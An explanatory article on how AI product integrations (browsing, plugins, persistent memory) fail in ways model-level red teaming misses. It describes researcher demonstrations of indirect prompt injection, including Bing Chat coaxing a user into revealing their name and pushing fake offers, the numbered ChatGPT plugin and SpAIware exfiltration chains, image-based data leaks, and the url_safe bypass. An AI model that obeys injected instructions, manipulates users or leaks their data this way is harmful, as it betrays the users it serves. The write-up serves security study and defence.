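# Failures from product integrations that model-level red teaming did not test

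## What does a product add to a language model, and what does a model-level red team see?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. On its own, it cannot open a web page, read a mailbox or delete a file. Companies that sell language models combine them with software that can do these things, and the resulting products have failed in ways that a model alone cannot. Some of these failures began with an attacker, and others with an ordinary request.

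Developers commonly red team a model before release. In red teaming, people or programs run structured tests to try to make a system fail before others do. Much of this is model-level red teaming, which tests the model alone, usually by sending it prompts and judging its replies. The testers need only a chat endpoint, an interface that accepts a user's messages and returns the model's text, with no tools, stored memory or outside documents. A product integration is anything else a product connects to the model, such as browsing, plugins, memory, document search or the ability to run commands. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which connected a model to a search engine in February 2023, was an early example, and researchers soon showed that a web page could steer it.

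### The parts of a product

The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the model's instructions, tools, permissions and confirmation steps, and it assembles the text that the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Before the user types anything, Codex builds a list containing general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions from several files, and the current working directory. It then adds the user's message to the end of the list.

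Other products add other things, and the authors of the pieces differ a good deal.

| Part of the model's input | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer of the model or the product |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or a third party that supplies the tool |
| User's message | The user |
| Persistent memory (notes that a product stores about a user and adds to the input in later conversations) | The product, drawing on earlier conversations and whatever they took in |
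| Results of retrieval (searching documents, mail or the web and placing the results in the input) | Anyone who can publish a page, share a file or send a message |
| Other tool results | Whatever service answered the call |

On the output side, a product adds tool calls, which are structured requests from the model that the surrounding software carries out, such as fetching a page or sending an email. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) explains the usual method in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The developer tells the model to request an action, such as a mail search, by writing a line in a fixed format. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt. Willison built a simple version in a few dozen lines of code. The model still produces only text, but a program now acts on that text, where before a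 person read it.

An agent is a model run in a loop. It chooses tool calls, sees the results and continues until it judges the task done. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, and the closing message to the user may be the least important output because the agent has already changed files on the machine. NIST, the US standards agency, defines agents in much the same way in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools.

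### One request, with and without a mailbox

Suppose a user types "summarise my latest email" into a chat endpoint. The model's input is little more than that sentence, which the user wrote. The model has no access to a mailbox, so it should say so, but it may invent a summary instead. In both cases it produces only text, which can't cause harm unless a person believes it.

The user could paste the email in. The model would then receive a stranger's words, but only because the user put them there, and its reply would still be text. Pasting is not perfectly safe, however. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exploit in which a website adds a hidden prompt to text that a visitor copies and later pastes into ChatGPT.

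When the same sentence goes to a product with mail access, the harness sends the model the developer's instructions, a list of tools (search, read, send, delete), any stored notes about the user, and the request. So far, all the text comes from the developer and the user, provided nothing bad has got into the notes. The model replies with a tool call for the newest message, and the harness fetches it with the user's own credentials. This first step has already moved private data, though only into the model's input.

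Next the harness adds the email to the input and queries the model again. The email's sender has now written part of the model's input, and for most mailboxes the sender can be anyone. The model may output a summary or another tool call. A simple harness will carry out that call like the first, whether it serves the user's request or follows an instruction in the email. If the product has permission to send and delete mail, a line of model output is enough to do either.

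When the model does write a summary, displaying it can be an action too. Willison points out that if a reply includes an image, the user's software will request that image from a web address, which can contain private data. Whoever runs the server then receives the data, without the user clicking anything. Moving private data out to a party who should not have it is called exfiltration.

The email also stays in the conversation after the model has handled the request. Codex, for example, includes the conversation history, with its tool calls, in the prompt for each new turn. In a mail product with the same design, the stranger's message would still be in the model's input when the user moved on to drafting a letter to the bank.

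### Injection and the confused deputy

People in the field have called this weakness prompt injection since 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if there were a firm boundary between them.

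In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. A user of a shop's chatbot might try to override the shop's instructions or make the bot reveal them. Greshake and colleagues observe that, up to early 2023, such attacks mostly involved people attacking their own session. Their paper introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or email. The attacker never talks to the model, and the victim is someone else, who has typed something innocent. The attacker can leave the instructions on a page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send them by email. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks of this kind that make an agent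 take a harmful action.

A model can obey instructions in a CV because it handles instructions and data in the same way, as text from which it predicts the next token. David C's title compares this problem with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat the visitor's text as a command, but they cannot build such a guarantee into a language model. They do try to mark the difference between instructions and data. In the interface that Codex uses, messages carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. David C regards training a model to favour instructions over data as an overlay on a technology that does not make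 the distinction. He thinks this training can lower the odds of a successful attack but cannot rule one out, and he predicts that the problem may never have a complete fix.

He would rather developers thought of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term predates language models by decades. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, with permission to record usage statistics in its own directory. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output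 overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not keep the two apart. He also noted that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Likewise, a model that summarises pasted text well can become dangerous when a product team gives it access to a mailbox, even though the model has not changed.

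The two cases need different remedies. Hardy could have the compiler state whose authority it was using for each file. He preferred a design that used a token, a "capability", that both identified a file and authorised writing to it. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers should therefore limit what it can do. He quotes a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule the mail assistant could read a stranger's email but could not then send or delete anything. Many people would find this a poor assistant. The obvious alternative is to ask the user to approve each action, but Willison doubted this would work because he expected users to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible.

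### Failures with no attacker

Hardy does not record whether the user at Tymshare meant any harm, but the billing file was lost either way. Agents can also do the same damage with or without an attacker. NIST separates the risk that an uncompromised model does damage through its own behaviour from attacks through hostile data and from models with deliberately planted backdoors. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more mundane causes: a faulty tool, a wrong setting, a recovery routine that repeats an action already done, and a false fact in memory that feeds later decisions. The paper is a submission to NIST from Perplexity, which sells agents to millions of users and so has reason to know about such faults, but the paper gives no count of them.

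In the mail product, a model asked to clear out old newsletters might accidentally delete a folder of contracts, even if nobody had planted anything in the mailbox. Coding agents have similarly deleted data from production databases, the live databases that businesses run on.

Attacks and accidents call for different evidence. For an attack, it matters whether there were real victims or only a researcher's demonstration, because a demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often criminals use it. Accidents usually come to light because of the loss they caused, and the hard part is working out which component was responsible. Some failures do not involve the model at all. For example, Li and colleagues cite a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that links models to local files and messaging apps. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on a user's machine after a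 single click.

### What each kind of red team tests

A model-level red team writes prompts, collects the replies and judges them against a list of harms. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) automates this process but still examines only prompts and replies. Its software generated variants of a curated set of prompts, sent them to a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, and scored each pair of prompt and reply with automatic detectors. Across six categories of threat, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, 21 of them severe, at 3.9 times the rate of human experts with the same number of queries.

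Model-level red teaming finds real problems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Microsoft's red team of a model that reads images as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture. The testers didn't need to connect the model to a mailbox or browser to find this.

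With the email request, a model-level red team would see the first of the two scenes above and little of the second. It could paste in a message containing planted instructions and check whether the model follows them. That test is useful, but the team could not check whether the product would then send mail, whose credentials it would use, whether a confirmation box would appear, or whether an image in the reply would load.

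*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) uses the terms micro-level and macro-level red teaming for this division. Micro-level red teaming focuses on the model, looking for the limits of its capabilities, edge cases and inherent risks. Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system over seven stages, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. This is much broader than testing a finished product, since it includes asking whether the product should be built at all. System-level testing in the narrower sense, with the model, harness, tools and permissions running together, is one part of it.

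The paper argues, without giving a count, that current practice focuses heavily on the micro level. Other papers give a similar impression. *When Search Goes Wrong* (2025) defines red teaming as designing adversarial prompts to elicit undesired outputs, and finds that most efforts have looked for toxic language in closed-text settings. The balance may be shifting, since *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls indirect injection a central problem in red teaming agents.

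Microsoft divides what it tests into "models", typically on a cloud endpoint, and "systems", which build models into assistants, plugins and other applications. By October 2024 its team had tested more than 100 products of both kinds. In one system-level operation, the testers first used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, then used an indirect injection to make the product write a script calling them, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. The second and third steps depended on software around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a model may fail against the finished product, and that a team that ignores the databases and filters around the model will probably miss vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit.

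Their testers also play ordinary users who run into failures by accident. In the mail product, a tester in that role might check what is missing after asking the assistant to tidy the inbox.

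## How did web pages take control of Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins?

Assistants that could search the web or handle mail had only just begun to reach the public when Greshake and colleagues set out to attack them, so the team built its own. The first version of their paper appeared in February 2023, the month Microsoft launched Bing Chat. A revision that spring added tests on GPT-4 and Bing Chat. The researchers carried out every attack in the paper as a demonstration, and they planted nothing in public sources that other people's searches could retrieve.

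### Mock assistants with search and mail

An early version of the team's chat app ran on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and a later one ran on GPT-4. The app's opening instructions listed the model's tools and the format for calling them. With these tools, the model could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a URL, read and send email, look up contacts, and save short notes.

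These tools were simulated. When the model output a search query, the harness returned a page the researchers had written beforehand, and when it output a request for new mail, the harness returned a prepared email. The researchers also set the sampling temperature to zero so that the model always output the most likely next token and other people could repeat the runs.

In the mail demonstration, the user asked the assistant to check for new messages. The only new message was a party invitation that also contained instructions for any digital assistant reading it. GPT-4 followed them. It looked up the address book, sent a copy of the message to all three contacts and told the user it had done so. If a contact's own assistant read the copy, it could send the message on again, which would make the email a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The published transcript stops at the three sent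 emails, so it does not show the message passing through a second assistant.

Two other demonstrations addressed the problem that long instructions on a public page are easy to spot. In one, the user asks where Albert Einstein was born. The model searches and retrieves a Wikipedia article with a short instruction in the middle, hidden in a comment that browsers don't display. Following that instruction, the model searches for a code word, and the search result contains the real payload. In the other, the team started with a model that an injection had already compromised and had it check a mock attacker's server for new instructions before answering each request. An attacker could then change the instructions long after the victim had closed the original page. Both demonstrations used a harmless payload that made GPT-4 answer like a pirate.

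The mock apps were easy to attack in one respect, because the researchers' harness passed emails and search results to GPT-4 as system messages, the role that OpenAI's interface reserves for the most authoritative instructions. This gave a stranger's email the same authority as the developer's own text. The researchers did instruct GPT-4 at the start to avoid prompt injections, but the attacks in the published transcripts still worked. Because the researchers wrote both the mock apps and the attacks, the tests on a product that Microsoft designed are stronger evidence.

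### Bing Chat in the Edge sidebar

Microsoft's browser, Edge, could show Bing Chat in a sidebar, where it could read the open page if the user turned that feature on. In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Greshake said that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when a sidebar conversation began. Text planted in the page could therefore reach Bing Chat without the user asking about the page, and it stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page.

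For the paper, the team wrote web pages, stored them as local files and hid instructions in HTML comments, which browsers don't display. For a public demonstration at the start of March 2023, they hid the instructions in text with a font size of zero. They then opened a page in Edge and chatted with Bing as an ordinary user might. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison called it a clever attack on the link between Bing and the browser.

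In the data theft demonstration, the researchers tried to get Bing Chat to find out the user's real name. They imagined a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers by planting text on sites they were likely to visit. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans, what work they did and, on learning that the user was a journalist, whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive online community, with an address that contained the scrambled letters of the name. Clicking the link could have passed the name to whoever ran the site. According to Greshake and colleagues, the injected text instructed the model to be persuasive without raising suspicion but did not suggest any technique, so the small talk and flattery came from the model.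 Vice reports that the researchers also got the bot to ask for an email address and a credit card number, on the pretext of placing an order.

In one fraud test, a web page made Bing Chat tell the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and needed to log in through a link to claim it. Bing Chat added, without being told to, that the offer would soon expire. Another page made it warn users that they would lose access to Bing Chat unless they confirmed their Microsoft account. A less obvious attack may be more dangerous. Bing Chat answered normally and listed links for further reading, but only the first two were genuine search results, and the last was the attacker's.

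Instructions injected through other pages corrupted Bing Chat's summaries. It contradicted the sources it cited, denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and recommended one brand of camera while presenting the recommendation as neutral. When the instructions were to hide the New York Times, it left the newspaper out of a news summary. When users asked about the newspaper directly, Bing Chat called it untrustworthy and in one session cited as evidence an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge. Users would have had to open the cited pages to notice any of this.

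Companies have since tried something close to the camera demonstration on real users. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) describes businesses that hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants recommend them. Microsoft now forbids website owners from using prompt injection against Bing's models, and Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* notes that Bing may demote or delist sites that do.

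Some attacks were unreliable. An instruction to stop Bing Chat from searching often succeeded, "although not consistently", and attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, were less successful. The researchers changed Copilot's suggestions in one file by putting instructions in a comment in another, but the effect weakened significantly in larger programs.

### Blocked in the chat box, accepted from a page

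In early 2023, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt (text written to get a model to ignore its restrictions). But when Greshake and colleagues put such a prompt on a web page, Bing Chat adopted the unrestricted persona and continued the conversation.

The researchers think Microsoft filtered the user's messages and the model's replies, but not the text that the harness fetched from outside. This is an inference, since Microsoft had not published the design, but it fits what they saw. The filter on replies was clearly running, because when Bing Chat began an answer that plainly broke the rules, such as instructions for making a bomb, the product deleted it partway through. But the persona was still there for the next question. Such a filter also wouldn't catch a friendly question about someone's name, because nothing in it breaks the rules.

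A red team tester who typed the jailbreak into the chat box would have seen Bing Chat end the session and might have recorded a pass. Yet the same model in the same product obeyed the jailbreak when it came from a web page. Scanning web pages with the existing filter would have helped only partly, because the researchers also encoded one of their attacks in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and Bing Chat decoded it and obeyed.

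The paper does not report how many blocked prompts the team tried by both routes, or give success rates for any of its attacks. The authors argue that rates are hard to define in open-ended conversations because the result depends on what the user asks and whether the manipulation lasts over several turns. They say that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show how little effort the prompts took.

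The researchers played the victims themselves, so they did not measure whether real users would be deceived. They acknowledge that the bot was sometimes obviously manipulative or told lies that few people would believe. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, and they did not test whether Bing's search would pick up a poisoned public page, because that would have meant publishing one. The experiments showed that text on a page the user had open could take over a commercial assistant, but they did not measure how many of Bing's users were at serious risk.

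Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action to protect customers and that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge". OpenAI, whose model powered Bing Chat, did not respond to Vice. The restriction to the preview limited who was exposed in March 2023, but the weakness was not specific to preview software. Microsoft (2025) still explained indirect injection with nearly the same scenario, in which a Copilot user asks for a summary of a web page that hides instructions in white letters on a white background.

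### How one plugin came to call another

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services, such as Expedia for flights and Instacart for groceries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* explains that users chose which plugins to switch on, ChatGPT added a description of each one to the model's input, and the model decided when to call them. OpenAI's red teamers had already found that plugins without safeguards could enable prompt injection and fraudulent email.

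All the plugins a user had switched on shared one conversation, so text returned through one could lead the model to call another. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, first saw this with the Expedia plugin. When he had ChatGPT read a web page, text on the page made it search for flights. That did little more than waste time, so he looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier, which links hundreds of everyday work tasks across mail, file storage and chat services.

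To use Zapier's plugin, people granted it access through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in a person's account on another service without learning the password. ChatGPT could then read the user's mail. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* sets out the attack that Rehberger demonstrated on 19 May 2023, using a browsing plugin called WebPilot:

1. The attacker places instructions in the text of a web page.
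2. A user who has both WebPilot and Zapier switched on asks ChatGPT to visit the page. WebPilot fetches it and returns the text to the model.
3. The model starts following the attacker's instructions.
4. It calls Zapier, which uses the access the user granted earlier to fetch the latest email.
5. The model condenses the email to 20 words, converts the summary into a form that fits in a web address, and appends it to an address on the attacker's server.
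6. It calls WebPilot again to open that address. The server receives the request, and the summary with it.

In Rehberger's demonstration, the user typed one innocent request. The attacker did not need to own the web page, because a comment on someone else's site could carry the instructions. Rehberger had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes paused to ask for confirmation, so his instructions told it not to ask and not to mention the page's content. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* quotes ChatGPT still announcing each step, including the plan to load the final address. A watchful user might have noticed, but probably too late to stop the attack. Willison called it the first working attack of this kind on ChatGPT plugins that he had seen. Neither man reports a real victim.

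As a precaution, OpenAI allowed its own browsing plugin to make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and did not let it submit forms. OpenAI acknowledged that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some risks. The last step of Rehberger's attack illustrates a risk that remains. Fetching a page sends its address to the server that hosts it, so anyone who can choose the address can use it to send a message.

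### The resemblance to cross-site request forgery

Web developers had met a very similar problem years earlier. In cross-site request forgery, a person logged in to one site visits another that an attacker controls. Code on the attacker's page makes the browser send a request to the first site, and the browser automatically attaches the person's login. The request looks like a valid one from that person, so the first site carries it out. Rehberger's example is a page that quietly changes the firewall settings on the visitor's home router.

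Johann Rehberger named his attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. Here ChatGPT takes the place of the browser, and Zapier that of the site. Zapier received a properly authorised call from ChatGPT and could not detect that an attacker had composed it. Like the compiler in Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy", ChatGPT had legitimate authority from one party and used it on behalf of another.

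Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out one way in which forged plugin requests are worse than forged browser requests. Browsers normally stop a malicious page from seeing the reply to a request it forges, so the request is mainly dangerous when it changes something. ChatGPT, however, added Zapier's reply to the conversation, where it was already following the attacker's instructions. A request that only read an email could therefore leak it, so even a plugin that could not send, buy or delete anything was worth attacking.

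Zapier promptly began requiring users to confirm actions while logged in. Without the login requirement, an attacker could have bypassed confirmation by telling ChatGPT to open the confirmation link in the chat. Websites defend against request forgery the same way, by requiring something the attacker's page cannot supply. This change protected only Zapier, and it did not make the model better at distinguishing the user's instructions from an attacker's.

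Rehberger wanted OpenAI to change ChatGPT as well, so that one plugin's output could not trigger another plugin by default. He also proposed showing users which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive. Either measure would have made plugins less attractive, since people wanted ChatGPT to look something up in one service and act on it in another.

### Images and links as a way out

As in the mail product described earlier, an attacker could use an image in the reply to get data out, without a click from the user or WebPilot's second call. ChatGPT and Bing Chat both displayed replies written in Markdown, a plain-text format in which a short piece of code stands for an image at a given web address. If the model wrote that code with part of the conversation in the address, loading the image sent that text to the attacker's server. The image could be a single invisible pixel.

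At the end of March 2023, Roman Samoilenko found that injected instructions could make ChatGPT leak chat data through image requests. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, explains that Samoilenko hid the instructions in text that visitors copied from a website and pasted into ChatGPT. Rehberger reached the same idea independently a few days later. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he showed that a browsing plugin removed the need for copying and pasting. When the user asked ChatGPT to read a page containing the instructions, a secret word from earlier in the conversation appeared in an image request to Rehberger's server.

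Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a web page whose instructions had no effect for the first two turns of conversation. Bing Chat then displayed an image whose address contained a summary of the page and the chat, along with a secret from elsewhere on the page. The delay would make it harder for a user to connect the leak with the page. An attacker who could post a comment or buy an advertisement on a site could use this method to steal whatever else the site was showing the visitor.

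Rehberger reported the Bing Chat flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him it had a fix. As far as he could tell from outside, Bing Chat now loaded images only from a few of Microsoft's own domains. He reported the ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI on 9 April. OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. OpenAI began checking image addresses in December 2023.

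Anthropic had fixed the same display flaw in Claude, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Google's Generative AI Studio, a tool for developers, had it too. Rehberger rated Google's case as only medium in severity because, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, the tool had no integration that could bring in outside content, so a victim would have had to paste in the attacker's text by hand. ChatGPT had the same flaw, but its plugins let strangers exploit it without that step.

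The flaw kept appearing in new products. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google's NotebookLM and Copilot Chat. GitHub fixed it by refusing images from untrusted domains. Links can carry data in the same way if the user clicks on them, and Willison reports that Amazon dealt with this by preventing Q from outputting any links.

Even a list of trusted domains can fail to prevent data theft if one of those domains will fetch other addresses on request. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, disclosed by the security company Varonis in June 2026. Copilot's reply contained an image address at Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it. The attack began with a specially made search link instead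 of a poisoned page.

### The plugin store

For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger downloaded the details of all 445 plugins in OpenAI's store, including Zapier, and found that 51 used OAuth. He took OAuth as a sign that a plugin could act for the user or see private data, so these 51 were possible targets, though not confirmed to be vulnerable. He tested only "a few" plugins and found several more that were vulnerable, some of which let an attacker steal secrets or run code on remote machines. He doesn't say exactly how many he tested or how many were vulnerable, so we can't work out from the survey what share of the store was unsafe.

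Rehberger's main example was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, where programmers keep their source code in public or private repositories. Again as a demonstration, he made a web page that caused ChatGPT to switch private repositories to public. This could expose all of a company's source code for its product, along with any passwords left in the code.

By then OpenAI had told developers in its guidelines that it would reject any plugin that did not request the user's confirmation before taking an action. Chat with Code had no such confirmation step, yet it was in the store. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its review process. He had contacted the company at least four times over several months with little or no response, and some plugin developers did not answer email either.

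A user's complaint on Reddit achieved more. The user said that ChatGPT had created an issue (a public note about a bug or task) on GitHub without being asked, while Chat with Code and a plugin for reading links were switched on. Rehberger thought it looked like an accident, not an attack. The discussion reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and within hours OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it did not ask for confirmation. The harm was trivial, and we have only the user's account of it, but it happened to an ordinary person using the product as intended. The removal also shows that OpenAI could enforce the rule quickly when it chose to. Rehberger noted that other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

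### The OAuth bugs that Salt Labs found

Salt Labs, the research team of the company Salt Security (2024), found another set of plugin flaws, which became public in March 2024. The flaws were mistakes in the code that handled logins, and none of the attacks required the model to read a malicious instruction. They are easy to confuse with Rehberger's because they involved the same store, the same login standard and, in one case, the same target, private GitHub code. SC Media describes three of the attacks.

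The most serious flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit that many developers used to build plugins. One such plugin, AskTheCode, let people ask questions about their GitHub repositories. To connect an account, the plugin requested an access token from PluginLab using the user's member ID. PluginLab did not check that the request came from that member. The ID was a hash of the user's email address, so anyone who knew the address could compute it. An attacker could therefore request a victim's token and use AskTheCode in ChatGPT to list the victim's private repositories, without the victim doing anything.

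ChatGPT itself had a flaw in how it installed plugins. An attacker could start installing their own plugin and send the final link to someone else. If that person clicked it while logged in to ChatGPT, the plugin was added to their account and could collect material from their conversations. A report on Vulners explains that ChatGPT did not check that the person finishing the installation had started it. This was cross-site request forgery in the original sense, carried out through a browser without involving the language model.

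The remaining mistake was that several plugins, including a chart-drawing plugin from Kesem AI, did not check where they were sending a login token. An attacker could put their own address in the login link, persuade the victim to click it, and receive a token for the victim's account.

A conventional web security tester could have found all three flaws without prompting the model. The fixes were also conventional, since a developer only has to check a member ID or a return address. No equivalent check can identify whose instructions a model is processing, so Zapier had to have the user approve each action.

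*Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) also reported severe flaws in how ChatGPT plugins authenticated users and protected their data. Salt Labs told OpenAI about its findings in July 2023 and the plugin developers in September, and they fixed the bugs before Salt published. TechTarget reports that Salt's researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the bugs.

On 19 March 2024, six days after Salt's announcement, OpenAI stopped users from installing plugins or starting new conversations with them. It had already introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services through a feature named Actions.

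## How does stored memory turn one bad page into a lasting leak?

In the Bing Chat and plugin attacks, a user could remove the attacker's instructions by closing the page and starting a new conversation. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated an attack that used the note-saving tool in their GPT-4 mock app to persist into a new conversation.

In the first session, an injection made the model save part of the attack in its notes. The researchers reset the model, and it behaved normally again. But when the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, it retrieved the saved text, followed it and went back to answering like a pirate. The attack was less likely to work by chance because the user had to ask for the notes, but the memory that OpenAI added to ChatGPT a year later did not require such a request.

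### How ChatGPT saves and reuses memories

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory feature on a small share of users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user can tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. If a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, ChatGPT may later suggest a jellyfish for the child's birthday card.

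The model saves a memory entry by calling a tool named "bio", which Rehberger found in ChatGPT's system instructions and described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI stores the entries separately from the conversations they came from, so deleting a conversation does not delete its entries. In every later conversation, the harness adds the saved entries to the end of the system instructions before the user types anything. The feature is on by default.

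Saving a stranger's text to memory moves it to a more trusted position in the model's input. A sentence on a web page first reaches the model as a tool result. If the model saves that sentence, it reappears in later sessions beside the developer's instructions, and it may read like something the user said.

In April 2025, ChatGPT's memory began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved entries. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. It describes a newer version of memory that continually updates a summary instead of keeping a list as the older one did. Users can correct the summary, but it may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on, so a planted detail might not appear there.

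### The report that OpenAI closed

In May 2024, Rehberger reported that outside content could write to this memory. When he referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each bullet point in it as a memory. An uploaded image could also add memories. Futurism reports that ChatGPT's memory came to include false claims that he was more than 100 years old and lived in the Matrix.

The browsing tool was harder to exploit. ChatGPT read his web page but at first refused to save anything from it. He got past this a few times by having the page request a picture and then a memory. He concluded that some of OpenAI's protection depended on the model's judgement, and that the surrounding software had no rule to block the memory tool after ChatGPT had read a web page. An injection could also create dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones.

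OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, which took the flaw out of the queue for security repairs. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning behind this decision. He does not say whether anyone working on the model's behaviour then examined the flaw. In his view, letting an outsider alter a user's stored data is a security flaw, regardless of why the model allows it.

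The label also affects which fixes people look for. Someone treating the problem as model safety would probably train the model to refuse such requests more often. Rehberger wanted the product changed so that it would not call tools automatically once outside content had entered the chat.

### The SpAIware chain

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a second report, with a working demonstration of data theft. He published it that September in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The attack worked against ChatGPT's app for macOS:

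1. The user asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document.
2. Text in it makes the model save a memory, which contains an instruction to send the user's messages to the attacker's server.
3. The user starts a new conversation, and the harness adds the saved instruction to the model's input.
4. With each reply, the model includes an invisible image whose address carries what the user has just typed to the attacker's server.

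The fourth step repeats for every message in every new conversation until the user finds and deletes the entry. ChatGPT's replies can leak the same way. Rehberger attacked only his own account and reports no real victims.

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a check on image addresses to stop such leaks. Before an app displays a link or an image, it can query a service called url_safe to find out whether the address is safe. However, the check ran in the app on the user's device, and OpenAI had added it only to the web version. Rehberger warned at the time that the iPhone app was still exposed. The macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 also lacked the check. A tester who tried the attack on the website could have seen url_safe block the image, while the same account leaked messages through the Mac app.

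OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247, which stopped the app from sending messages out through images. But a web page or document could still make ChatGPT save a false entry to memory, and the harness would still add that entry to later conversations.

Such an entry can do damage without sending any data out. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger planted a memory that the user wanted every question answered with a maintenance notice. ChatGPT then gave that answer in every new chat. The user could recover by deleting the entry, but only if they thought to check the stored memories. ChatGPT shows a "Memory updated" notice when it saves a memory, and Rehberger advised users to click on it and check what was saved.

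### Getting around the later defences

OpenAI also tried to separate browsing from memory. The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT opened web pages through a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. This should have limited what a malicious page could steal, but ChatGPT still read SearchGPT's answer in the conversation. A comment on a blog could make SearchGPT end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT, which ChatGPT followed as though they were part of its own earlier reply. Tenable's researchers used this to plant a memory that made ChatGPT leak private data with every later response.

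Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains how the researchers also got past url_safe, a check that always accepted bing.com addresses. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to other sites. Nobody could add data to those addresses, so the researchers prepared a page for each letter and had ChatGPT spell out the stolen text by loading the page for each letter in turn.

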